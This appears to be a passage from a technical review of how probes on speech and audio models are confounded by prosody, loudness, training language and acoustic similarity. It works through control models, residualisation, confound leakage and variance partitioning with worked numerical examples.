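Whether prosody counts as a confound depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can extract sentence structure from speech, prosody is legitimate evidence, because people use it for this too. *Prosodic Structure Beyond Lexical Content* (2025) cites an experiment in which the prosody of recordings stripped of their words primed listeners towards different readings of a sentence. According to the prosodic bootstrapping theory, infants use these cues to find phrases before they know the words. Speech models might do the same. Orhan and colleagues found that syntax emerged after less training in speech models than in text models of similar size, and suggest that audio contains helpful cues.

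Prosody is a confound for any claim that a model represents grammatical relations independently of how a sentence sounds. Synthetic speech makes such a claim harder to judge because the synthesiser generates pauses and intonation from the written sentence, possibly including its commas. A probe may therefore be detecting structure that the synthesiser put into the sound.

A researcher could test the second claim by removing the pauses, flattening the pitch and evening out the word lengths, then running the same probe again. If the score did not drop, the model would not depend on those cues. Ambiguous sentences would be the most useful for testing the first claim. In "She hit the man with the stick", for example, "with the stick" can modify either "hit" or "the man". A speaker could record the sentence once for each reading. If the probe's tree changed to match the intended reading, neither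 word order nor word identity could explain the change.

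## Models trained on another language

The Dutch experiments on sentence structure did not show whether the models had learned about Dutch in particular or about speech in general. To find out, researchers use a control model trained on another language, so that it has been trained on human speech but not on the language under study.

### Subtracting one score from another

Suppose a researcher runs the same probe for English phonemes on four copies of a network. Let U be the score of the untrained copy, N the score after training on non-speech sound, F the score after training on foreign speech and E the score after training on English. Then

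E = U + (N − U) + (F − N) + (E − F).

N − U is the gain from learning about sound in general, F − N is the further gain from learning about speech, and E − F is the gain from learning about English.

The equation is always true, because every term on the right except E cancels. Interpreting the differences this way requires three assumptions. The training sets must differ only in the kind of sound they contain, not in hours, speakers or recording quality. The foreign model must have learned nothing particular to English, which fails if the two languages share words. A one-point difference must also mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, but if F is already 97 percent, E − F cannot exceed 3 points, however much English the last model has learned.

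Even then, some of E − F may be acoustic. An English *t* typically sounds different from a French one, and training on English helps a network represent the English *t* more precisely.

### Brain recordings and listeners

Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of all four kinds of model in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. They trained separate wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch on about 600 hours each of English, French, Mandarin and acoustic scenes, with speech and other human sounds filtered out of the scenes. They also kept a copy with random weights.

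The probe predicted brain activity instead of phonemes. The data came from 412 people who listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language during functional MRI, which tracks activity in small blocks of the brain called voxels. For each voxel, a linear regression predicted the signal from the model's representations and was scored by the correlation between predicted and actual signals in held-out data.

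Training on acoustic scenes raised the average correlation across voxels by 0.006 over random weights. Foreign speech added another 0.002, and the listener's own language added 0.002 more. With so many participants, even these small differences were highly significant.

MRI signals are noisy, so no model could reach a correlation of 1. Millet and colleagues estimated the achievable maximum by predicting each listener's signal from the average of the other listeners' signals. An appendix to *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* gives scores as a share of that maximum for the largest group of English speakers.

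| Training | Whole cortex | Superior temporal sulcus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 21.8% |
| Acoustic scenes | 16.4% | 26.9% |
| Foreign speech | 17.6% | 29.1% |
| English speech | 18.8% | 31.3% |

Across the cortex, the untrained network accounts for 13.9 of the English model's 18.8 points. Training adds 4.9 points, of which 2.5 come from general sound, 1.2 from speech and 1.2 from English. The superior temporal sulcus, a region involved in speech processing, has higher scores but similar proportions. Much of the match between model and brain therefore does not depend on knowledge of language, probably because both respond to the same changes in the sound.

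The 1.2 points for English could also reflect differences between the recordings. When Millet and colleagues trained versions of the network to transcribe the same speech collections, the error rates were 28.6 percent for English, 13.9 percent for French and 4.6 percent for Mandarin. The collections evidently differed in difficulty as well as language. Results from French and Mandarin listeners could help separate the effects of difficulty and language, but 351 of the 412 participants spoke English, so English speakers dominate the overall averages.

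Millet and colleagues also gave an ABX test to 386 other people, half of them English speakers and half French speakers, and ran the same test on the models. People did better on their native language, and models did better on the language they were trained on, although the evidence was much weaker for the models (p < 0.05, against p < 10⁻¹⁸ for people). The random and acoustic-scene models did worst.

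The effect of a model's training language may not be robust. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) cites earlier work that found no native-language advantage in phone discrimination for wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT.

### Dutch, English and multilingual training

The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* compared four wav2vec 2.0 models of the same size. One was trained on 831 hours of Dutch, one on 960 hours of English audiobooks, one on 600 hours of acoustic scenes, and one on 100,000 hours of European Parliament recordings in 23 languages.

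A linear probe for 37 Dutch phones, tested on speakers who were not in its training data, did best on the Dutch model. The models were about equal at the end of the convolutional layers, and the Dutch model's advantage emerged in the Transformer layers. This advantage was less clear in an ABX test, which compares raw distances between representations. The researchers suggest that information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the representation, so a trained probe can find it but it has little effect on overall distances.

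The advantage on phones was small, which the paper attributes to the many sounds that Dutch shares with English and other European languages. The Dutch model separated vowels that English lacks, such as the one in *huis* ("house"), more clearly than the English model did.

The English model also outperformed the acoustic-scene model on tests of Dutch words. Cognates probably do not explain this, because only a few of the words, such as *hart* ("heart"), resemble English ones. The researchers think the English model represents the acoustic differences between words better. If so, training a model on speech can improve a word probe's results even when the model has not learned the words.

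They also fine-tuned each model to transcribe Dutch, using 78 hours of read speech. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so this is not a probe, but the subtraction can still be done with the published error rates. The last column below shows how much of the Dutch model's improvement over the acoustic-scene model remains after subtracting the English model's improvement.

| Test recordings | Acoustic scenes | English | Dutch | Share specific to Dutch |
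|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read speech, as in fine-tuning | 43.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 34% |
| Audiobooks | 58.6% | 32.3% | 15.4% | 39% |
| Short read sentences | 78.4% | 47.9% | 21.0% | 47% |
| Telephone calls and news | 75.7% | 53.1% | 25.2% | 55% |
| Face-to-face conversations | 94.9% | 84.4% | 65.6% | 64% |

Each of the three models has the same training in every row, but the share nearly doubles. The most likely reason is genre, because the Dutch training data included conversations, while the English data was all audiobooks. Subtracting the English score from the Dutch one therefore also measures the effect of training on casual speech. The researchers give the same explanation for the larger gaps on conversations in their probing results.

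The multilingual model can't serve as a foreign-language control, because its training included 4,500 hours of Dutch, more than five times as much as the Dutch model had. It still made more errors than the Dutch model on all five tests. Parliamentary debates may be poor preparation for other kinds of speech, or learning 23 languages at once may leave less capacity for each. *Probing phoneme, language and speaker information in unsupervised speech representations* (2022) found some evidence of such a disadvantage in models trained on both English and French. Their continuous vectors distinguished phonemes about as well as those of single-language models, but clusters made from the vectors distinguished them less well.

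### Learning German, then French

A foreign-language control can also show whether a model retains anything from a language after training switches to another. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used this approach to simulate international adoptees, who can retain traces of a birth language they no longer understand. They took about 1,000 hours each of English, French and German from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by thousands of speakers. Using a single collection reduces the differences in genre and recording conditions that complicate the Dutch comparison.

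The models learned to transcribe speech, with transcripts as training targets, so the results may not carry over to self-supervised models. In one of six language orders, a model trained on German and then switched abruptly to French. The control model trained on English before French, so it had also switched languages but had never been trained on German. A third model trained only on French.

After 4,000 training updates in French, the German-first model seemed to have lost what it had learned about German. When Plantinga and colleagues connected its audio encoder to the original German decoder, the decoder predicted the next piece of text with 25.9 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was 25.4 percent with randomly shuffled audio representations, so it was getting almost no useful information from the audio.

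They then trained a linear probe on each of the encoder's 12 layers to identify 51 phonemes shared by the three languages. This avoids testing a French-only model on sounds that French lacks, although a shared phoneme can still sound different in each language. The study plots the accuracies without listing them, but reports these tests on German phonemes:

| Layers | German-first better than French-only | English-first better than French-only |
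|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes (p = 0.0011) | yes (p = 0.019) |
| 5–8 | yes (p = 0.013) | unclear (p = 0.057) |
| 9–12 | no (p > 0.9) | no (p > 0.9) |

The English-first model's advantage in the lowest layers shows why the control is necessary. Some of the difference between the German-first and French-only models comes from early experience with a related language. Without the control, all of that difference would look like memory of German.

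As expected, models trained first on the tested language outperformed the controls in all six language orders, both in layers 1 to 4 and in layers 5 to 8. The p-value was 0.016 (1/64) in both cases, the lowest this test can give with six pairs. It does not measure the size of the difference.

Plantinga and colleagues excluded 5 of their 93 models because the phoneme probe scored below 50 percent at the middle layer. Two of these were English-first controls, which left four controls and six German-first models in the comparison above. Selecting models by the measure under study can bias the results. Dropping the two weak controls probably raised the control average, which would make the German-first models' advantage over the controls look smaller and the controls' advantage over French-only models look larger.

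Retraining the models on German gave the clearest result. The German-first models reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only models and 12.8 percent fewer than the English-first ones. If a French-only model needs 1,000 steps, a German-first model needs 857, which is 143 fewer, and an English-first model needs about 983, which is about 17 fewer.

Comparing the models' representations gives a very different split. Plantinga and colleagues measured the similarities between 500 German recordings in each model, then tested how closely these still resembled the similarities in a German-only model. On a scale where 0 is the resemblance expected between models of different languages and 100 is that expected between models of the same language, the German-first models scored 8.3 and the English-first models 6.3, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. By this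 measure, most of the apparent trace of German could come from experience with any Germanic language.

The traces were strongest in layers 1 to 4, below the layers where phonemes were easiest to identify. Swapping these lowest layers between German-first and French-only models reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping other parts of the encoder. Early training on German therefore seems to have left mainly fine-grained knowledge of sound. This knowledge is specific enough to German to survive the control, but it is not evidence of abstract phonemes.

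### When the control is too good or too bad

A mismatch between training sets can raise or lower the foreign model's score. If its training recordings are noisier or come from fewer speakers, it may score badly for reasons unrelated to language. Noise can also determine whether a language effect appears. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* describes an experiment with contrastive predictive coding in which training on clean speech made models worse at foreign phonemes, as happens in people, but training on noisy child-directed speech did not.

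Extra hours of training can have the opposite effect, as they may have done for the French model in the noun experiment. Poli and colleagues found that more training on Japanese made a model better at telling English sounds apart, and that more training on English did the same for Japanese sounds, because the two languages share many sounds.

Training on one language can also help a model represent sounds that language lacks. *[b] = [d]* (2026) tested English-trained models on sounds from other languages, using analogies in which subtracting *t* from *d* and adding *p* should give *b*. About two thirds of the 468 analogies included a sound that English lacks. WavLM succeeded on 93 percent of all the analogies, HuBERT on 45 percent and wav2vec 2.0 on 39 percent, compared with 19 percent for MFCCs. A foreign model can therefore encode a good deal about the sounds of a language it wasn't trained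 on, and subtracting its score excludes that information from what is counted as language-specific.

Cognates and loanwords have a similar effect on tests of meaning, because a model trained on another language may have learned something about the shared words. Choosing unrelated languages reduces the problem. Poli and colleagues similarly left out the Germanic languages when they pretrained models on multilingual speech before training them on English or Japanese, so that the English models would not have an unfair advantage.

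### Testing both models on both languages

A crossed design can cancel out many of these differences. Suppose a researcher tests an English model and a Japanese model on both languages. Each score is the sum of the model's general quality q, the ease of the test e, and a bonus b if the training and test languages match. The English model's lead on the English test is

(q_E + e_E + b) − (q_J + e_E) = q_E − q_J + b,

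and the Japanese model's lead on the Japanese test is q_J − q_E + b. The average of the two leads is b, because the differences in quality cancel.

Suppose better recordings give the English model 5 extra points in both languages, and each model gains a bonus of 2 points when tested on its own language. The English model then wins by 7 points in English and by 3 in Japanese. Averaging each model's lead in its own language, (7 − 3)/2, still gives the correct bonus of 2. If each model instead wins in its own language, general quality cannot explain the result. That pattern is the most convincing outcome, although a real language effect can exist without it, as in this example.

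In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway*, Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023) used HuBERT models trained on English and Mandarin to predict activity recorded by electrodes on the brain's surface while people listened to both languages. The English model predicted English speakers' responses better when they listened to English, and the Mandarin model predicted Mandarin speakers' responses better when they listened to Mandarin. Predictions from a spectrogram were not significantly more accurate for one language than the other in either group, so it is unlikely that one set of recordings was easier to predict from.

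But this comparison changes the listeners along with the model. Understanding their own language might make people's brain responses easier to predict from any good speech model. Using the English and Mandarin models to predict the same listener's responses to the same recording would separate the two explanations.

A better-matched experiment comes from Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*. They used two pairs of English and Japanese training sets:

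| Style | English | Japanese | Speakers in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 19 h 30 min | 19 h 33 min | 96 |
| Spontaneous | 9 h 13 min | 9 h 11 min | 20 |

They trained a separate model on each set and ran ABX tests on each one using held-out speech from all four collections. This also addresses a confound that the formula misses. If the English training and test recordings come from the same collection, their shared style or microphones could produce the bonus. Training a model on read English and testing it on spontaneous English removes that match but keeps the language the same.

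Models did better on their training language, while a change of style made no discernible difference to average accuracy. Of 1,295 pairs of sounds, 81.7 percent were easier to distinguish with a model trained on the matching language. Models trained on Japanese were particularly poor at distinguishing English "r" from "l", but not "w" from "y", a distinction both languages make. An hour of training was enough for the difference on "r" and "l" to appear.

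These models, which were not neural networks, sorted 10-millisecond slices of sound into clusters. Schatz and colleagues checked whether the clusters corresponded to phonemes. The clusters outnumbered phonemes by more than ten to one, and each was typically active for about a quarter of a phoneme's duration. Ten recordings of the same sound in the same word activated about two different clusters when they came from one speaker and about three when they came from different speakers. The models thus had a clear native-language advantage without having learned anything like a phoneme.

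## Emotion in speech: removing measured acoustic features

Foreign-language and non-speech controls change what the model was trained on. Another approach is to measure suspect features of the sound, such as loudness and pitch, and remove them before probing. This is difficult for emotion because speakers use the same features to express it. In *Tracing a Sparse Emotion-Control Circuit in LLM-Based Text-to-Speech* (2026), researchers transferred emotion information into a speech generator's internal activity. Transferring anger raised the pitch and energy of the generated speech, and transferring sadness lowered both.

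Loudness, like prosody in the syntax tests, is legitimate evidence that a model can detect anger in a voice, but it is a confound for the claim that the model represents anger separately from simple properties of the sound. It is a confound for both claims if it comes from recording habits, such as an actor leaning towards the microphone for angry lines. The words spoken can also be a confound. *Residual Speech Embeddings for Tone Classification* (2025) removes linguistic content from speech representations to isolate the tone of voice.

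Most of the recordings in this field come from small groups of actors who each perform every emotion. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained seven published emotion recognisers twice, first with the same actors in the training and test data and then with different ones. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. They attribute the drop to models memorising speakers. Identifying the actor doesn't reveal the emotion, so the shortcut must be more specific, such as learning how one actor sounds when angry. For several models, the first setup also put altered copies of the same recordings in both the training and test data. The data for a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 had no such copies, and its accuracy still fell by 7 to 26 points.

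### Emotion in five speech language models

Peng and Nuchged studied five speech language models, which take a recording and a written question and reply in text. The models had to classify each speaker as happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings were 4,900 clips by 91 actors from the CREMA-D collection and 10,073 clips by 10 actors from the VESUS collection. In VESUS, the actors read the same neutral phrases in every emotion, so the words don't indicate the emotion.

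The models answered correctly 47.4 percent of the time on average, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. A linear probe on the internal state that produces the answer reached 75.2 percent accuracy, so the models had more information about emotion than their answers showed.

To look for this extra information, Peng and Nuchged took a late layer and excluded the directions aligned with the scores of the four answer options. From the rest, they selected three directions that separated the emotions well for half of the actors. A probe on these three numbers per clip scored between 48.1 and 94.9 percent on the other actors. The acoustic controls cover only these three numbers, so they do not show how much emotion information would remain in the whole state.

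### Decoding from descriptors alone

The first control, an acoustic-feature baseline, is a probe trained only on ten descriptors of each clip: its duration, the fraction that is voiced, five measures of pitch and three of loudness. It reached 64.0 percent on CREMA-D and 34.3 percent on VESUS. Adding ten more descriptors, including measures of roughness and of the balance between high and low frequencies, raised the scores to 66.4 and 37.8 percent.

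Surface sound is a serious alternative explanation for the CREMA-D results. Angry clips in CREMA-D are on average 13.7 decibels louder than sad ones, and a random angry clip is louder than a random sad one 98 percent of the time. In VESUS, the average difference is 5.5 decibels, and the angry clip is louder 74 percent of the time.

Phi-4-MM scored 66.8 percent on CREMA-D, almost the same as the twenty descriptors, while the other four models scored at least 82 percent. On VESUS, all five models beat the descriptors by at least 10 points. But twenty numbers are a crude summary of a recording, so this advantage could still come from a more detailed description of the sound.

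### Regressing the descriptors out

The second control is residualisation. Let A be a table with one row per clip and one column per descriptor, plus a column of ones for the intercept. Let H contain the three numbers from the model for each clip. The procedure is:

1. Using only the training actors' clips, find the weights W that minimise the total squared error ‖H − AW‖².
2. With the same W, compute the residuals R = H − AW for the training and test actors.
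3. Train a new probe on the training residuals and measure its accuracy on the test residuals.

Peng and Nuchged did this with ten descriptors and again with twenty. In a third version, they replaced AW with predictions from gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and can capture curved relationships. The table shows the probe's accuracy in percent, with results for the third control, loudness equalisation, in the last column.

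| Model and recordings | No removal | 10 descriptors, linear | 20, linear | 20, trees | Equal loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CREMA-D** | | | | | |
| Qwen2-Audio | 94.9 | 85.6 | 83.2 | 75.2 | 94.9 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 94.0 | 84.7 | 83.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85.8 | 65.5 | 63.0 | 56.2 | 85.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 82.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 80.2 |
| Phi-4-MM | 66.8 | 41.3 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 65.5 |
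| **VESUS** | | | | | |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 60.6 | 53.7 | 51.4 | 46.3 | 58.4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 56.3 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.1 | 49.3 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 54.4 |
| Phi-4-MM | 48.1 | 42.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 47.5 |

Every score stayed above chance. On CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio and Audio-Flamingo-3 kept more than 70 percent of their margin above chance after the strongest removal, while Phi-4-MM kept less than a quarter. Peng and Nuchged conclude that the measured features do not fully explain the scores. They add that the remaining margin may include acoustic cues they did not measure, so it is not by itself evidence of an abstract representation of emotion.

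### What removal leaves behind and what it deletes

A linear regression can miss a feature even when the researcher has measured it perfectly. Let a be a clip's loudness relative to the speaker's normal level, and suppose the model represents only how far the loudness is from normal, as h = a².

| Clip | a | h | Predicted h | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad, quiet | −1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | −2/3 |
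| Angry, loud | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The best straight line through these points is flat, so the regression subtracts the same amount from every clip. A probe on the residuals can still separate neutral clips from emotional ones perfectly, using only loudness. Gradient-boosted trees could remove this cue. Neither method would remove an unmeasured cue, such as a tremor in the voice, unless it varied with the measured features.

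The opposite error occurs when a feature and the label share variance. Suppose now that h represents anger perfectly, equaling 1 for angry clips and −1 for calm ones regardless of loudness, and that the angry clips in the data happen to be louder.

| Clip | a | h | Predicted h | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, shouted | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Angry, raised voice | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Calm, quiet | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
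| Calm, very quiet | −3 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |

Before removal, a threshold at zero classifies all four clips correctly, but afterwards no threshold gets more than three right. Loudness predicts 80 percent of the variance in h, so regressing it out also removes most of the information about anger.

This second error probably affected the results on CREMA-D. Peng and Nuchged used the three numbers from each model to predict the acoustic descriptors. The best-predicted descriptor was always a measure of loudness, and the numbers explained 62 to 75 percent of its variance. When they compared only clips of the same emotion, the most variance explained for any descriptor was between 6 and 37 percent. Much of the link with loudness therefore comes from differences between the emotions, so subtracting loudness is likely to remove information about emotion too.

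A more selective method would include the emotion label as a predictor when fitting W to the training clips, then subtract only the part attributed to loudness. In the second example, this method would subtract nothing, because h does not change with loudness among clips of the same emotion, but it would subtract everything if h were a copy of loudness. Errors in measuring loudness would still make the weight on loudness too small, leaving some of its effect in h.

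### When removal adds information

Removing a confound can also add information about it to the features. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested an extreme case in which the "confound" was the answer itself. They trained a decision tree to predict which bank customers would open a term deposit. Its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after they supposedly removed the answer from the features. When they first shuffled the features so that they contained no information about the customers, the AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The subtraction had shifted the features by tiny amounts that differed between customers who opened a deposit and those who did not, and the tree could use these shifts to separate the two groups.

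Hamdan and colleagues also found that removing depression from speech features led to an overestimate of how well those features predict attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Similarly, *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports that removing age, sex and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores from speech features, which the researchers interpret as a leak.

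Leaks occurred with nonlinear classifiers in the benchmark tests by Hamdan and colleagues, but results from Huo and Dunbar suggest that they can also occur with linear probes. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, removing phoneme labels raised a linear probe's phoneme accuracy from 46 to 78 percent. Accuracy reached 100 percent when the researchers skipped standardisation, which gives every feature the same mean and spread. They suggest that the probe used differences in shape between the phonemes' distributions.

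For example, suppose a feature equals 10 in a tenth of *s* frames and 0 in all other frames, including every *m* frame. The average for *s* is 1, so subtracting each phoneme's average moves the other nine tenths of the *s* frames to −1 and leaves every *m* frame at 0. Both averages are now zero, but the two sounds have become much easier to tell apart.

Shuffling can reveal some of these leaks. In the emotion study, one could shuffle the model's numbers among the clips while keeping each clip's descriptors with its emotion label, then repeat the removal and probing. Any accuracy above chance would come from the removal. Peng and Nuchged do not report this test, although their linear probe and continuous descriptors make a large leak less likely. Overfitting is a bigger worry with the trees. If they fit the training clips too closely, the training residuals will differ from the test residuals,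 and accuracy could fall even if the model's information about emotion does not depend on the descriptors.

### Equalising loudness and editing recordings

For the third control, Peng and Nuchged set every clip to the same average level, ran the models again, and repeated the selection of directions and the probing. No score changed by more than 2.2 points. Even when probes trained on the original clips were tested on the equalised ones, they scored within 3 points of their earlier results.

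Overall volume is therefore not the main cue. But equalising volume leaves pitch, the spectrum and changes in loudness within the clip almost untouched, so a shout played quietly still sounds like a shout. The models may also discard overall volume on their own. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) found that scaling the loudness of a whole recording hardly changed the tokens derived from HuBERT and two other speech models, and attributed this to internal normalisation. Peng and Nuchged raise the same possibility for their five models.

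For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, equalising loudness lowered the score by 1.3 points, while regressing out ten descriptors lowered it by 25.5. The comparison is not exact, since the descriptors also include pitch and duration. But regressing out loudness also removes whatever tends to accompany it, such as the tension in a raised voice or the emotion itself, whereas equalising loudness leaves them in the recording.

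Features other than volume are harder to edit, because changing one usually changes others. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people reading neutral sentences during an experiment in which they put a hand in ice water or warm water. A probe on an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni detected pain with 74.1 percent balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on clips with and without pain. A classifier using 88 acoustic features reached 65.7 percent. With three levels of pain, the acoustic classifier did slightly better than the probe, reaching 47.1 percent compared with the probe's 45.0 percent.

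Li and colleagues then edited one property at a time and measured how the probe's output changed. They expressed each acoustic change relative to the speaker's normal variation. On this scale, making speech 35 percent faster shifted one measure of loudness about three times as far as it shifted the speech rate. To allow for distortion from the software, they also processed recordings without changing the property. They classified the effect of speech rate as an artefact because editing the rate made the probe more likely to indicate pain on average, with no clear difference between faster and slower speech.

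The edits also showed that a feature can correlate with a label without much affecting the probe. Average loudness had the strongest correlation with pain ratings, at 0.41, but raising it by one standard deviation moved the probe's output by only 0.13 standard deviations. Shifting the balance towards high frequencies moved the output by 0.62 standard deviations. Regression on natural recordings cannot easily separate these effects when the features vary together.

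### Low-level features and brain activity

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used residualisation to test whether speech models match the brain because of meaning or because of sound. Six people listened to and read the same stories during functional MRI. The researchers regressed low-level features out of each model's representations, one set at a time, and then used the residuals to predict brain activity. The features included spectrograms, counts of letters and phonemes, and the pairs of neighbouring phones in each two-second stretch. They fitted W by ridge regression, which minimises

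‖H − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the added term discourages large weights.

Before the features were removed, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper predicted activity in late language regions, which respond to both speech and writing. Afterwards, their predictions there fell to chance, though they still predicted activity in early auditory regions. The text models BERT, GPT-2 and FLAN-T5 kept most of their accuracy in late language regions. Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models lack the semantic information that matters in these regions, and that low-level features largely explain earlier matches between speech models and the brain. A follow-up, *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024), further trained three speech models on brain recordings and reports better semantic understanding.

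The remaining match in early auditory regions is hard to interpret because the speech models might retain nonlinear functions of the measured features, rather than additional features that matter to the auditory cortex. Oota and colleagues argue that linear removal is enough because their brain predictor is also linear. But in the example with h = a², a linear probe could still use loudness after loudness had been removed linearly.

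In the late language regions, the method may have removed too much. Regressing phone pairs out of BERT reduced its match there by 20 to 40 percent, although BERT trains only on text. Oota and colleagues suggest that phone pairs help identify short words. Removing them can therefore delete information about which words occurred, along with any meaning linked to those words. The same could have happened to the speech models. But the text models kept most of their match after the same removals, so the method does not delete all information about meaning. Any semantic information the speech models had was evidently weaker than in the text models or harder to separate from the sound.

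## Sound categories and music theory in audio models

The link between a spoken word and its meaning is mostly arbitrary, so "dog" and "puppy" sound different despite their related meanings. Sounds other than speech are more closely tied to their sources. Two dogs' barks have similar spectra because similar bodies produce them, so a probe for "dog" can succeed by detecting a typical bark. A probe for "musical instrument" has to group sounds as different as those of a piano and a drum.

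Sound and meaning are also entangled in how people group everyday sounds. Gygi's *Subcategorizing environmental sounds* describes a 2007 study in which listeners rated and sorted such sounds. The main clusters were vocalisations, impacts and continuous sounds, and the acoustic attributes varied with the semantic ones.

### Matching names to sounds

Ngo and Kim (2024), in *What Do Language Models Hear?*, tested whether models trained only on text encode anything about how things sound. They put phrases of the form "the sound of" plus a class name through a text model, and recordings of the class through an audio model. Their probe consists of two linear projections, W₁ for the text vector t and W₂ for the sound vector s. Training raises

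cos(W₁t, W₂s)

when the name and the recording belong to the same class, and lowers it when they do not.

The recordings came from the 100 most common classes in FSD50K, a collection of about 50,000 labelled clips. Ngo and Kim trained the probe on 70 classes and tested it on the other 30, using five random splits. For each test clip, the probe ranked 144 class names, and the result counted as correct if the right name was in the top three. Random guessing would be correct 2.1 percent of the time (3/144).

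They ran two controls, one with the text vectors shuffled among the classes and one with untrained networks. The table averages the results over ten text models.

| Audio model | Real text vectors | Shuffled text vectors | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE, self-supervised | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| AudioMAE, also trained on sound labels | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| PaSST | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| PANN | 5% | 2% | 2% |

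The best pair, PaSST with the text model GPT-2 XL, reached 25 percent. The held-out classes prevent the probe from memorising the answers, and the controls make it unlikely that the general shape of the two sets of vectors explains the match.

Acoustic similarity between related classes could still explain much of it. With PaSST and GPT-2 XL, the correct name was in the top three for 91 percent of bass drum clips but came first for only 2 percent. The training classes closest to "bass drum" were "drum kit" and "snare drum", both in text and in sound. The probe had learned to place snare drum recordings near the words "snare drum". Bass drum recordings sound similar, so the probe probably places them in the same area. The name "bass drum" is also nearby because people write about the two drums in similar contexts. This could happen even if the text model had no information about what a bass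 drum sounds like.

A probe could reach scores of this size by identifying only the broad family of a sound. If it narrowed each clip to the right family of 12 names and then picked three at random, the correct name would be among them 25 percent of the time.

Shared words may help too, as they do with "hunting dog". The closest text neighbours of "bass guitar" included "acoustic guitar" and "electric guitar", and "female speech" was closest to "male speech". Shared words can also mislead. In one test with PANN, the nearest text neighbour of "wind" was "wind instrument", and the probe never correctly named a recording of wind.

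This objection does not undermine Ngo and Kim's narrower conclusion that the two sets of vectors have a similar structure, since related things do lie close together in both. Their claim that text models encode "grounded knowledge of sounds" needs a harder test. One could restrict the probe's choices to names from the same family, such as different drums, so that identifying the family would not help.

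Another explanation for PaSST's lead is that its training included FSD50K's own labels, so the test classes were new to the probe but not to the audio model. The self-supervised AudioMAE trained without labels and still scored 8 percent, so exposure to the labels cannot explain the whole effect.

A category probe can succeed on a network that has had little experience of everyday sounds. In *Crossing the Species Divide*, Cauzinille, Miron and colleagues (2025) probed speech models on animal and environmental recordings. HuBERT, trained on 60,000 hours of English, reached 72 percent accuracy on 50 sound classes, where chance is 2 percent. VGGish, a network trained to label sounds, reached 77 percent. A HuBERT with random weights averaged only about 10 points above chance across the tasks. Poli and colleagues found transfer in the other direction, with training on animal calls and rain helping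 a network distinguish speech sounds.

### Dividing the explained variance

*Intermediate acoustic-to-semantic representations link behavioral and neural responses to natural sounds* (Giordano, Esposito and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of model used to explain how people and their brains respond to everyday sounds. The acoustic models measured properties such as loudness, pitch and roughness. The semantic models were text models applied to descriptions such as "crying baby". The third kind were neural networks trained on audio, mainly to name the source of a sound.

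Each model gives a distance between every pair of sounds. A regression combines these distances to predict how dissimilar people judge the sounds to be, or how much the brain's responses to them differ. R² is the share of variance the regression predicts in data not used to fit it.

Because the models overlap, Giordano and colleagues used variance partitioning, which fits the regression with every combination of the three groups and compares the scores. With A for acoustic, S for semantic and N for network,

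- unique to A = R²(A,S,N) − R²(S,N)
- shared by A and N only = R²(A,S) + R²(S,N) − R²(S) − R²(A,S,N)
- shared by all three = R²(A) + R²(S) + R²(N) − R²(A,S) − R²(A,N) − R²(S,N) + R²(A,S,N)

Suppose the scores are 0.20 for A, 0.15 for S, 0.30 for N, 0.27 for A and S, 0.33 for A and N, 0.34 for S and N, and 0.36 for all three. The parts are then:

| Predicted by | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Acoustic models only | 0.02 |
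| Semantic models only | 0.03 |
| Networks only | 0.09 |
| Acoustic and semantic | 0.01 |
| Acoustic and networks | 0.10 |
| Semantic and networks | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.07 |
| **Total** | **0.36** |

In this example, the semantic models alone predict 0.15, but the acoustic models also predict 0.08 of that. The calculation cannot show whether listeners used sound or meaning for the shared 0.08. Residualisation would assign it to sound, and testing the semantic models alone would assign it to meaning. Partitioning leaves it unassigned, which better reflects the evidence when category and sound vary together.

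Twenty people sorted 80 sounds by how different they seemed. The networks predicted these judgements better than either the acoustic models (p = 0.018) or the semantic models (p = 0.042). The semantic models uniquely explained more of the variance in the judgements than the acoustic models did (p = 0.006). When another 20 people sorted written descriptions of the same sounds, the semantic models predicted their judgements best.

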